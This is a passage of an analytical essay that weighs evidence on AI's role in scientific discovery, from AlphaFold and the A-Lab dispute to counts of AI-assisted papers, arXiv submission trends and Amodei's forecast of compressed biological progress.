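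King's next robot, Eve, screened chemical compounds for possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next compounds. Kitano credits it with identifying TP-470, originally developed as a cancer drug, as a possible treatment for malaria. King considers Eve the ancestor of today's "self-driving" laboratories, which search efficiently for a better drug, catalyst or material but do not need to form hypotheses about why it works. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported his estimate that there were already around 100 robot scientists.

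### AlphaFold and the 2024 chemistry prize

AlphaFold is the strongest example of AI's importance to a Nobel-winning discovery. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes how his team at Google DeepMind built it. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. By 2018, the first AlphaFold led the field but wasn't accurate enough to be useful. The team then redesigned it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted structures to nearly atomic accuracy in an international blind test. More than three million scientists have since used its database.

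In 2024, the Nobel committee gave half the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold, and the other half to David Baker for designing new proteins. The committee honoured Hassabis and Jumper for building a method, which fits the work they did, since they chose the problem and relied on decades of experimental data from other laboratories. Kohli still describes current AI systems as tools that scientists use.

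A 2026 editorial, *Editor's view*, takes the opposite position and cites AlphaFold as a case in which AI, rather than human scientists, began to uncover truths about nature. This is reasonable for individual protein structures, because no person worked out most of those in the database. But it poorly describes the discovery that won the prize, which was a general method for predicting structures.

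The disagreement also depends on what science is for. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* says the fundamental goal of science is to build models that predict what will happen in the real world. By that standard, AlphaFold does what a scientist should. But the Nature article describes another AI model that could predict planets' orbits without learning the laws of physics. Such a model might fail in situations unlike its training data, where someone who knew the laws would not. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a large impact and make further understanding possible. AlphaFold probably meets all three criteria, although its users have to supply much of the understanding.

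### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was meant to automate the synthesis of predicted materials. Software proposed recipes for materials that calculations had identified as stable, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. The system then analysed each product with X-rays and tried another recipe if the first one failed. In November 2023, its developers reported in Nature that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

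Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that the automatic X-ray analysis was often poor and that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds.

Their main objection concerned disorder. Suppose a calculation predicts a crystal in which two kinds of metal atom alternate regularly. Real samples often have the same atoms mixed at random over those positions, and chemists may already know that mixed version. The two versions produce similar X-ray patterns, except that the ordered crystal has some extra weak peaks. Software that checks only for the predicted material can match the strong peaks and report a success even if the weak ones are missing.

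Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that people could analyse the samples more carefully, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defence is fair for the robots, which did make solid materials from recipes the software had chosen. But a claim to have discovered new materials depends on identifying them correctly. The critics object to that step, and running the laboratory for longer would only have produced more misidentified samples.

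Counts of predicted materials need even more caution. Kohli reports that DeepMind's system GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials, including 380,000 that should be stable, and estimates that this was equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress. He also says that laboratories must still make and test the promising ones. The 800-year estimate therefore measures the number of candidates available, not how much people know about real materials.

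### Language models in the laboratory

Systems built on language models can work in many more fields than Adam, because they can read papers that nobody has translated into formal logic. Google's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses and refine the best ones. King points out that the system has no fully automated way to test these hypotheses, so people must do the experiments.

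Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, a puzzle that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had studied for about a decade. They had concluded, but not yet published, that the DNA acquires tails from various viruses and uses them to enter new cells. In 2025, Co-Scientist ranked the same idea first after about two days. New Scientist later reported that Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the team that already described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that this solved the puzzle, but that was a smaller step than first reports suggested.

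Don Swanson made a discovery of this kind in 1986 by connecting findings from separate papers. Some papers linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper connected fish oil to the syndrome directly, but Swanson combined the findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. Language models should be good at finding such connections because they can read far more papers than any person, though a connection remains a hypothesis until someone tests it.

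FutureHouse's system Robin covers more of the research cycle. It searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and experiments, analyses the results and revises its hypotheses. Asked to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for another eye disease. People carried out the experiments, which showed an effect in cells. This is one of the strongest laboratory results so far, because the system both proposed a treatment and interpreted the new data. But many drugs that work in cells fail in patients.

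Yaghi describes an even more striking gain in speed. His group makes porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide, and he says that developing one for this purpose used to take three to ten years. The group gave ChatGPT a page and a half about the chemistry and the accuracy checks it needed. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but the group would never have thought of a few of them. After three cycles of experiments over two weeks, the group had a material that was more crystalline than any reported before. This is a laureate's account of his own work, given in a talk, and it doesn't show how long the same laboratory would have needed without ChatGPT. However, other chemists can measure the material's properties.

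In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts may be true. "Helped discover" could mean that Claude recognised something in the group's findings that the group had missed, or that it completed an interpretation the group had nearly reached. The first would be a much larger achievement. Neither would show that a machine had chosen an important question by itself, because the group had been working on the system for years.

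### Why credit is hard to assign

A difficulty in all these cases is that an AI system rarely starts from nothing, and outsiders seldom know exactly what information it had. Some of that information is public, such as the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on, but some may be private, such as unpublished findings a researcher shared with a model in conversation.

The question itself can contain a large hint. Suppose a puzzle has 1,000 plausible explanations and the wording of a question leaves only 10. Narrowing 1,000 possibilities to one requires about 10 bits of information, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The question supplies log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and the AI supplies the remaining 3.3. By this measure, the person who asked did two thirds of the work, and a report that gives only the AI's answer omits that contribution. The measure is crude, because the last step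 may require an insight and the earlier ones only routine knowledge.

An experiment could settle some disputes more fairly. In the enzyme case, Anthropic could run the same model many times with and without the Copenhagen group's findings. If the model reached the result in 60% of runs with the findings and in almost none without them, the findings were essential. If it succeeded about equally often with and without them, the group's contribution to that result was small. The test is fair only if the model did not see the findings, or news of the discovery, during training.

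Jedlička argues that people may now do little more than define an objective, prompt the AI and supervise it, without providing the main knowledge or creative contributions. This describes some projects well, but defining the objective can be the most creative part, and it will matter more if answers become easier to find. Yaghi expects asking the right questions to become much harder than finding the answers.

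The physicist Stefan Hell, who won the chemistry prize in 2014, adds that a discoverer must recognise which findings matter. He compares a machine that lacks this judgement to the Vikings, who reached America and reported what they had found without changing the world. Kitano's second requirement, that the system explain the value of its discoveries to others, covers this.

### Does any case meet Kitano's requirements?

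The table shows who did most of the work at each step.

| System | Question | Hypothesis | Experiment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | People | Machine | People | Machine |
| BACON | People | Machine | People | People |
| Adam | People | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| AlphaFold 2 | People | Machine, as predicted structures | People | People |
| A-Lab | People | Machine, as recipes | Machine | Machine, disputed |
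| Co-Scientist | People | Machine | People | People |
| Robin | People | Machine | People | Machine |

The enzyme discovery is missing because the public accounts don't make clear who supplied the hypothesis or the interpretation.

No system meets Kitano's requirements. AlphaFold is important enough but has very little autonomy, and Adam completed the cycle of research but made only modest discoveries. None of the systems chose its own field or main question, so none reaches level 4. King similarly judged in August 2026 that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. The closest a system has come to choosing its own target may be in mathematics, where Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead proved a different statement about the zeta function.

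The missing step may be easier than the record suggests, because developers have had little reason to let a machine choose its own research topic. Companies and funders want answers to their own questions. Kitano foresaw this and warned that systems that follow their owners' priorities are less likely to make unexpected discoveries. A system could therefore be capable of level 4 work for some time before anyone uses it for that.

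Equipment is also less of an obstacle than it was for Adam. Kitano cites an analysis which found that commercial robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental methods in 1,628 biomedical papers. It is harder to connect those robots and let software recover from failed experiments, and some experiments will stay slow however well a machine plans them.

The Nobel prize will be little help in testing the 2030 forecasts. Yaghi notes that a discovery usually needs years to prove its value, and expects AI to shorten that wait very little. If a machine makes a Nobel-quality discovery in 2029, experts will probably have to judge its importance long before a Nobel committee does. They could make that judgement easier to trust by agreeing beforehand on how much human help to allow and asking developers to keep a complete record of what their systems received.

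## Counting AI's share of new scientific papers

Researchers estimate AI's share of new science by counting papers, because a few celebrated discoveries can't show it. They have looked for words that language models overuse, read authors' disclosures, and checked whether fields have suddenly started to publish more. The results differ widely. At the end of 2025, about 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In August 2026, about 14% of new mathematics papers disclosed that AI had contributed to their substance.

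### Words that language models overuse

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "underscore", more often than scientists used to. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 such words. The words can appear in papers on any topic, and some are as ordinary as "these" and "potential".

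For each word, the researchers calculated the share of abstracts that contained it. They fitted a straight line to the years 2018–2022, before language models were in wide use, and extended it to 2025. This line is their counterfactual, an estimate of how often the word would have appeared if nobody had used a language model. The line predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain "these", but 50% did.

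To turn such gaps into a share of papers, let β be the share that authors wrote with AI help. If h is the chance that a paper written without AI contains the word, m the chance for a paper written with AI, and q the share of all papers that contain it, then:

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β. For "these", that minimum is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues got higher minimums by checking whether a paper contained any word from a large set, and they chose the set with the highest reliable minimum. Since nearly every recent paper contained at least one word from that set, they treat its minimum as an estimate of the true share.

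| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |

The figure for full papers is highest partly because a typical paper has about 5,000 words, and AI help with any passage can be enough to count the whole paper. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

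These estimates depend heavily on the counterfactual line. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of words, and 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one of them. Their estimated AI share of 68% implies that the line predicted about 84% of papers would have done so without AI. If changes in scientists' own vocabulary meant the correct figure was 90%, the AI share would fall to 50%.

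*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, points out that people may have picked up these words in speech and now use them without AI. Other people avoid the best-known ones. "Delve", for example, peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found signs that scientific prose was already changing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But when it tested different dates for the break, that month gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons.

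Other methods give different estimates. Two earlier studies had language models write sample texts to estimate m, then applied the results to the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024. One put the AI share at 35% and the other at 18%. A study of articles from several large publishers put it at 57% for 2025. However, more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing. AI-assisted writing has clearly become common in biomedicine, even if 89% is too high.

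Word counts also don't show whether a chatbot corrected someone's English or devised the experiment. Much of the use is probably for help with language. The estimate for 2025 is 72% for countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% for countries where most are. South Korea has the highest estimate, at 85%, and the United Kingdom the lowest, at 28%.

The method can also miss important contributions. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines word use in 2.5 million papers from five disciplines between 2015 and 2025. Words typical of language models spread most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics, where notation leaves less room for them. Yet in 2026, AI's contributions to results grew most visibly in mathematics.

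### What mathematicians disclose

Mathematicians post most of their new work on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. It requires authors to disclose significant use of AI to generate text. Jin and colleagues examined all 32,944 mathematics submissions from 1 March to 20 August 2026 for statements about AI. They separated substantive use, which here includes help with formalising or verifying a result, from help with wording, code or references.

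| | March | April | May | June | July | August (to the 20th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 5,265 | 5,097 | 5,525 | 6,106 | 6,464 | 4,487 |
| Any disclosed AI use | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 14.9% | 24.1% |
| Substantive AI use | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 14.1% |

Substantive use of AI rose tenfold in about five months, from 1.39% to 14.09%. Of the 1,712 papers with substantive use, 72% reported that AI helped construct a proof, while only 9% reported that it helped formulate the problem. People seem to have chosen most of the questions, as in the laboratory sciences.

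Over the whole period, 13% of papers in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics disclosed substantive use of AI, compared with about 2% each in numerical analysis and partial differential equations. AI may be better at some kinds of mathematics, but mathematicians in some fields may also be more willing to admit using it.

Jin and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read and label the papers, and required it to support each label with a quotation. More than ten volunteers are checking a sample by hand but haven't finished, so nobody knows the error rate yet. The sample comes from about 5,000 papers that mention an AI model by name, so the check will catch wrong labels more easily than missed disclosures.

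Some of the results look wrong. The model labelled 510 of 717 named open problems as fully resolved, based on what the authors wrote. These include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and a theorem that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. The papers on these two probably formalised the old proofs. The study also gives an average length of 1.93 pages for papers that average over 105,000 characters, which can't be right. These errors don't directly affect the count of disclosures, but they are a good reason to wait for the manual check.

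The disclosed share is too low because some authors don't disclose their use of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that explicit acknowledgement of AI help is still rare. The effect on the growth rate is less clear, because authors may have become more open about using AI during 2026. If the proportion of users who disclosed it rose from 30% to 60%, a tenfold rise in disclosures would mean only a fivefold rise in use.

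### The surge in submissions

Counting submissions requires neither detecting AI text nor relying on authors to admit using it. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) fitted a steady growth rate to arXiv's monthly submission totals, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays. He then searched for the months in which a change in growth rate would most improve the fit, penalizing each added change.

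He found two changes after the pandemic. The first came in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and resulted from the expansion of AI research itself. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing at about 8% a year until November 2025. The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released models that could work for long periods with little supervision. From December to September, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend.

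In this table, which also leaves out computer science papers, growth compares January to September with the same months of the previous year.

| Field | Above or below trend | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Theoretical high-energy physics | +14.5% | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Experimental high-energy physics | +14.6% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Astrophysics | +8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
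| Quantitative biology | −12.0% | 19.7% | −3.4% |

Contaldi concludes that AI increased output most in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. High-energy physics is a useful test of this because its theorists and experimentalists share conferences and a publishing culture. Output growth jumped among the theorists and slowed among the experimentalists. But both groups' output was about 15% above trend, so that measure shows no difference between them, although the experimental trend is noisy.

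Mathematics submissions more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Growth in the number of authors accounts for two thirds of this increase on a logarithmic scale, and higher output per author and smaller teams account for the rest. The share of papers with a single author rose from 29% to 37%. AI may be doing work that a co-author would once have done, or it may have enabled more people to write mathematics papers.

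In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, more than in any earlier month. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Contaldi expected the limit to have a modest effect because most of the new papers came from people who submitted only one or two. In mathematics, 23.5% of September's papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so at most that share could have exceeded the limit. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025.

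Contaldi's study is an example of the change, because Claude, under his direction, retrieved the data, ran the analysis and drafted the text in less than four hours.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared mathematics with other fields rather than with its own past. It used synthetic control, a method that weights other fields so that their average closely matches mathematics in earlier years. The weighted average of 18 other arXiv categories stayed within 2% of mathematics in each year from 2022 to 2025. For January to August 2026, it predicted 42,113 mathematics papers, but arXiv listed 47,127, or 11.9% more. Reasonable changes to the method gave excesses of 9.6% to 14.9%.

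They repeated the test on other categories, and mathematics stood out most among the 15 they could fit well. It would come first by luck one time in 15, so this is fairly strong but not overwhelming evidence.

The 11.9% figure probably understates AI's effect, because AI may have increased output in the comparison fields too. If AI raised submissions by 23% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere, the synthetic control estimate would be only about 12% (1.23 / 1.10). Contaldi's 26.5% may overstate the effect, because it includes anything else that raised submissions in 2026.

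Nee and colleagues also found an increase in very prolific authors. The share of mathematics authors with at least five papers in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the highest individual total rose from 20 to 44. Most of the growth is broad, as Contaldi says, but a small group has become much more productive.

Growth in submissions doesn't always match disclosed AI use. Submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled between the two Septembers, more than in any other large branch of mathematics, yet only 4% of the field's papers from March to August disclosed substantive AI use. The increase may have come mostly after August, or many authors may not disclose their AI use.

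### When AI might reach half of mathematics papers

The midpoints of Jin and colleagues' March and August disclosure data are 147 days apart. If substantive AI use keeps growing exponentially at the average rate between those dates, it will double every 44 days and reach half of all mathematics papers at the end of October 2026.

Exponential growth would soon push the share above 100%, so an S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off, is more realistic. On this curve, the odds (the share with AI divided by the share without it) grow at a constant rate. They rose from 0.014 in March to 0.164 in August, and at that rate would reach 1, or half of all papers, in late November. Fitting the curves to all six months gives slightly later dates.

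| Data used | Exponential growth reaches half | Logistic growth reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| March and August | end of October 2026 | late November 2026 |
| All six months | mid-November 2026 | mid-to-late December 2026 |

A back-test suggests these dates are less certain than they look. A logistic curve fitted to the March and June figures would have predicted a share of 8% in August, when the actual share was 14%, and would have had the share reaching half in late February 2027. Growth sped up in the summer, and it could slow just as suddenly. The logistic curve also assumes that every author will eventually use AI in this way and disclose it. If only 40% ever do, the disclosed share will never reach half.

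The September submissions provide a rough check. If mathematics had kept growing at its earlier rate of 7.3% a year, it would have had about 4,230 papers outside computer science that month. It had 8,203, so the extra papers made up 48% of the total. If all of the extra papers depended on AI for their substance and none of the others did, AI's share would already have been 48%, about twice what the two curves through March and August predict for mid-September. Either assumption could be wrong, because AI may have helped only with the writing in some of the extra papers, and it may have supplied proofs in papers that people would have written anyway. Repeating the disclosure count, as Jin and colleagues recommend, would be a much better test.

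Even if the share reaches half, AI won't necessarily be producing most new mathematical knowledge. A paper counts in full even if AI only proves one lemma or formalises an old theorem. If AI supplies a quarter of the content in half of all papers, it supplies an eighth of the total content.

AI's share can also rise because people publish more minor papers. Suppose mathematicians write 4,000 papers a month without AI, and AI then makes another 4,000 possible. AI's share is then half of all papers. But if the new papers are on average a fifth as important as the old ones, they provide only a sixth of the total value (800 / 4,800).

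Mathematics is also a small part of science. In the first eight months of 2026, arXiv listed mathematics papers at a rate of about 70,000 a year. Nee and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.82 million scientific articles worldwide in 2022, so half of all mathematics papers would be little more than 1% of that total.

### Effects on output, novelty and breadth

Studies of individual researchers could show whether AI causes them to publish more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues applied an AI detector to the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. They counted an author as adopting AI in the first month the detector flagged one of their abstracts. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which mainly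 covers the social sciences.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argued that this way of dating adoption creates an apparent gain even if AI has no effect. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of an author's n papers in a month is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Authors are therefore more likely to "adopt" AI in a busy month. The month before adoption, which serves as the baseline, can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual. For example, suppose an author writes one paper a month on average, with random variation, and the detector flags 15% of papers at random. On average, the baseline month has 0.85 papers and later months have 1, which looks like an 18% gain.

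To test this, Renault and colleagues reproduced the arXiv analysis and then replaced the AI detector with rules that could not detect AI.

| What counts as adopting AI | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector flags an abstract | 43% |
| An abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The AI detector flags an abstract before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied that the problem is real but doesn't explain the whole increase (*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, 2026). More frequent random flags produce a larger false gain, so a fair comparison uses random flags at the same rate as the detector's. With both at 14.7%, output after the first flag was still about 13% higher with the detector (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). In another test, they compared authors who had adopted AI with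 authors who had not yet done so, and found a gain of about 7%.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused either gain, since ambitious authors may both adopt new tools and write more. Contaldi's finding that submissions outside computer science stayed on trend from 2023 to 2025 is also consistent with a modest effect. These estimates predate the more autonomous models, so they don't measure how much those models raised output in 2026.

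Higher output may come with lower quality. Nee and colleagues report that the original Kusumegi study also found more complex language and declines in several indicators of quality. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers in four large collections cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025. Invented references were more common in subfields with more AI-assisted writing (correlation 0.44). This shows that some authors don't check what AI writes, although a paper with an invented reference may still contain a correct result.

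*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The study compared papers that used AI as a research method with other papers, in a sample of over a million, and called a paper creative if it was both novel and widely cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth, a large difference given that a typical paper has about a 10% chance of being there. Researchers who applied existing AI tools tended to combine known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new concepts.

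But the study needed ten years of citations for each paper, so most of its evidence must predate large language models. A chemist who trained a model on experimental data in 2012 had to do much more work than someone who asks a chatbot for a paper today. AI tools might also attract researchers who were already more creative.

AI could help individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to a summary by Nee and colleagues, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. However, AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists. One plausible reason is that AI works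 best where data is already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established topics.

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for such narrowing across whole disciplines and found little sign that language models had caused it. They measured how much the technical terms in random pairs of papers overlapped. The average overlap hardly changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science did narrow, but it had been narrowing steadily since 2015, as more of its researchers turned to deep learning. Biomedicine seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases used in licences, data statements and similar notices.

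These findings are compatible, because a change in a small part of a field may barely affect the field's average. If 10% of a field's papers are AI-assisted, both papers are AI-assisted in only 1% of random pairs. If these papers were 5% closer to one another than other papers are, the field's average would fall by 0.05%. If half the field's papers were AI-assisted, they would form a quarter of the pairs, and the average would fall by 1.25%. The data from Bekkerman and colleagues end in 2025, before AI-assisted papers became common in mathematics.

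## The forecast that AI will compress decades of science into years

Scientists can publish more papers without learning any faster, so we can't test forecasts about the pace of progress by counting papers. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He called the result the "compressed 21st century".

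### When the clock starts

The forecast applies only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei used the term for a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, which could work alone for days or weeks, control laboratory equipment through a computer and run as millions of copies. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote him as saying that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036.

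On 30 June 2026, Amodei said "we don't know for sure" whether AI will become a general-purpose scientific collaborator, though "we're seeing the beginnings of it", according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*. He didn't claim that the period of compressed progress had begun, and Buntz reports no date from him. At the same event, Zubair Jandali, who markets Anthropic's products to life-science companies, went further and claimed that Claude could already "run the work".

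The end of the period is as hard to judge as the start, because nobody will observe what biologists would have achieved by 2076 without AI. A fair test would need a list, written now, of advances biologists expect to take 50 years.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine adds. Amodei similarly asked how much extra intelligence helps a field that already has plenty, and what holds the field back instead. He named five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

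Amodei argued that the returns are high in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of its progress. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things. One is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise it could be used this way. Amodei took such delays as a sign that the field lacked insight more than equipment, and guessed that powerful AI could make discoveries of this kind ten times as often.

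He was sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments take a fixed time and must be done in sequence. He thought clinical trials could go faster, since many are slow only because the drugs barely work and regulators need a lot of data to detect an effect. The COVID-19 vaccines, which worked well, won approval in about nine months.

CRISPR is a good example, but it was chosen in hindsight, when it is easy to find an observation that people should have followed up sooner. Thousands of other observations would have led nowhere, and those are much harder to count. A machine in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out from among them.

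The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has a broader objection, which he calls the "Andy Grove Fallacy". Grove, a former head of Intel, complained in 2007 that drug companies lacked the urgency of chip makers. Lowe replied that learning how the body works doesn't speed up the way chip development does, because engineers designed chips and nobody designed the body. Amodei said in June that he "basically" agreed about the complexity, but expected AI to help people make sense of it. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led the research behind two of Novo Nordisk's best-known drugs, said at the same event that the industry would have to listen to Lowe for "probably" another ten years.

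### The bottleneck formula

One can put a number on the effect of slow steps. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

total gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a project takes five months at a desk and five in a laboratory, and AI does the desk work 20 times faster, the project takes 5.25 months instead of ten. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would still take five months.

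| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Gain if AI is 2× faster | Gain if AI is 20× faster | Gain if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 38% | 1.2× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 52% | 1.4× | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 6.9× | 10× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 10× | 20× |

A factor of 20 is plausible. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz found in December 2025 that Claude behaved like a strong graduate student working at 20 times the speed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. At that speed, AI would have to do about 95% of the work to produce Amodei's tenfold gain. Researchers who can hand over only a third of a project would gain little from an even faster AI.

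The best reply is that the formula holds the number of experiments fixed. Suppose one in ten drug candidates works in patients. If AI chose better candidates and half of them worked, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if no trial ended sooner. Knudsen expects this kind of gain, with fewer candidates failing because researchers understand their targets better. Amodei's factor of ten probably depends on such gains, since he accepts that many experiments will stay slow.

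Evidence for better choices is still thin and comes from early stages of research. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that the company Divergence Labs used Claude to design about 35,000 molecules in a month for a possible allergy treatment. Initial experiments found 23 that did one of the two required jobs, and three of those seemed to do one of the jobs better than the standard drug. Another company, BigHat Biosciences, used automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks. At that rate, testing 35,000 molecules would take nearly seven years, so progress depends mostly on which ones people test first.

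Companies have mostly found AI useful outside the wet lab. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% in the wet lab. But paperwork can be a bottleneck. At the drug company Enveda, manufacturing documents had taken up to 75% of some chemists' time, and Claude cut the time for one manual review by 89%. If all of that paperwork shrank as much, those chemists could do up to about three times as much work in total.

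### How much of a scientist's time could AI take over?

The largest study of these shares is Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which analysed 207,049 research sessions with Claude. An automatic system sorted them by field and task. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) compares the sessions, from August and September, with how researchers spend their working hours:

| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
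|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% | not given |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists use Claude least for collecting data and forming hypotheses, relative to the time they spend on those tasks. Use also varies between fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that use follows what AI can already do rather than which tasks researchers call most important for discovery.

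新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) also reports the study's estimate of how much of a new research project AI could take over if scientists made full use of its present abilities. The range is 27% to 52% of researchers' time, with a median of 38%. By the formula, output would then rise 1.4- to 2.1-fold, even if AI did its share instantly. The site reports potential gains of 2.02-fold for statistics and 1.96-fold for computer science, which correspond to handing over about half the work. Nobody has yet measured gains of this size across a field.

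For more complete automation, the study's upper limits on the gain are 15- to 16-fold in desk-based fields and 3- to 4-fold in laboratory fields. A 16-fold gain could mean that people still do a sixteenth of the work, or that AI does everything 16 times faster. If AI did everything else instantly and physical work did not speed up, the laboratory limits would mean that physical work takes a quarter to a third of researchers' time. That is plausible for an average project, given that data collection of all kinds takes 28.6% of the time. But in a field where physical work takes 40% of the time, the gain could not exceed 2.5-fold unless robots or better planning sped up that work too.

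All these shares measure researchers' hours, while Amodei's forecast is about calendar years. A mouse study can last two years but need only a few hours of attention a week. Saving those hours would let the researcher run more studies at once, but each would still take two years. If each study depends on the result of the last, only five fit in ten years, however well they are planned. Hours saved are therefore a poor guide to how quickly biology can advance. They could overstate the speedup because of this waiting, or understate it because running many studies in parallel may make some later rounds unnecessary.

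### What scientists report

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who had joined an OpenAI plan that gave them free access to its models. They classified more than half a million messages and surveyed 251 of the participants about their gains from AI.

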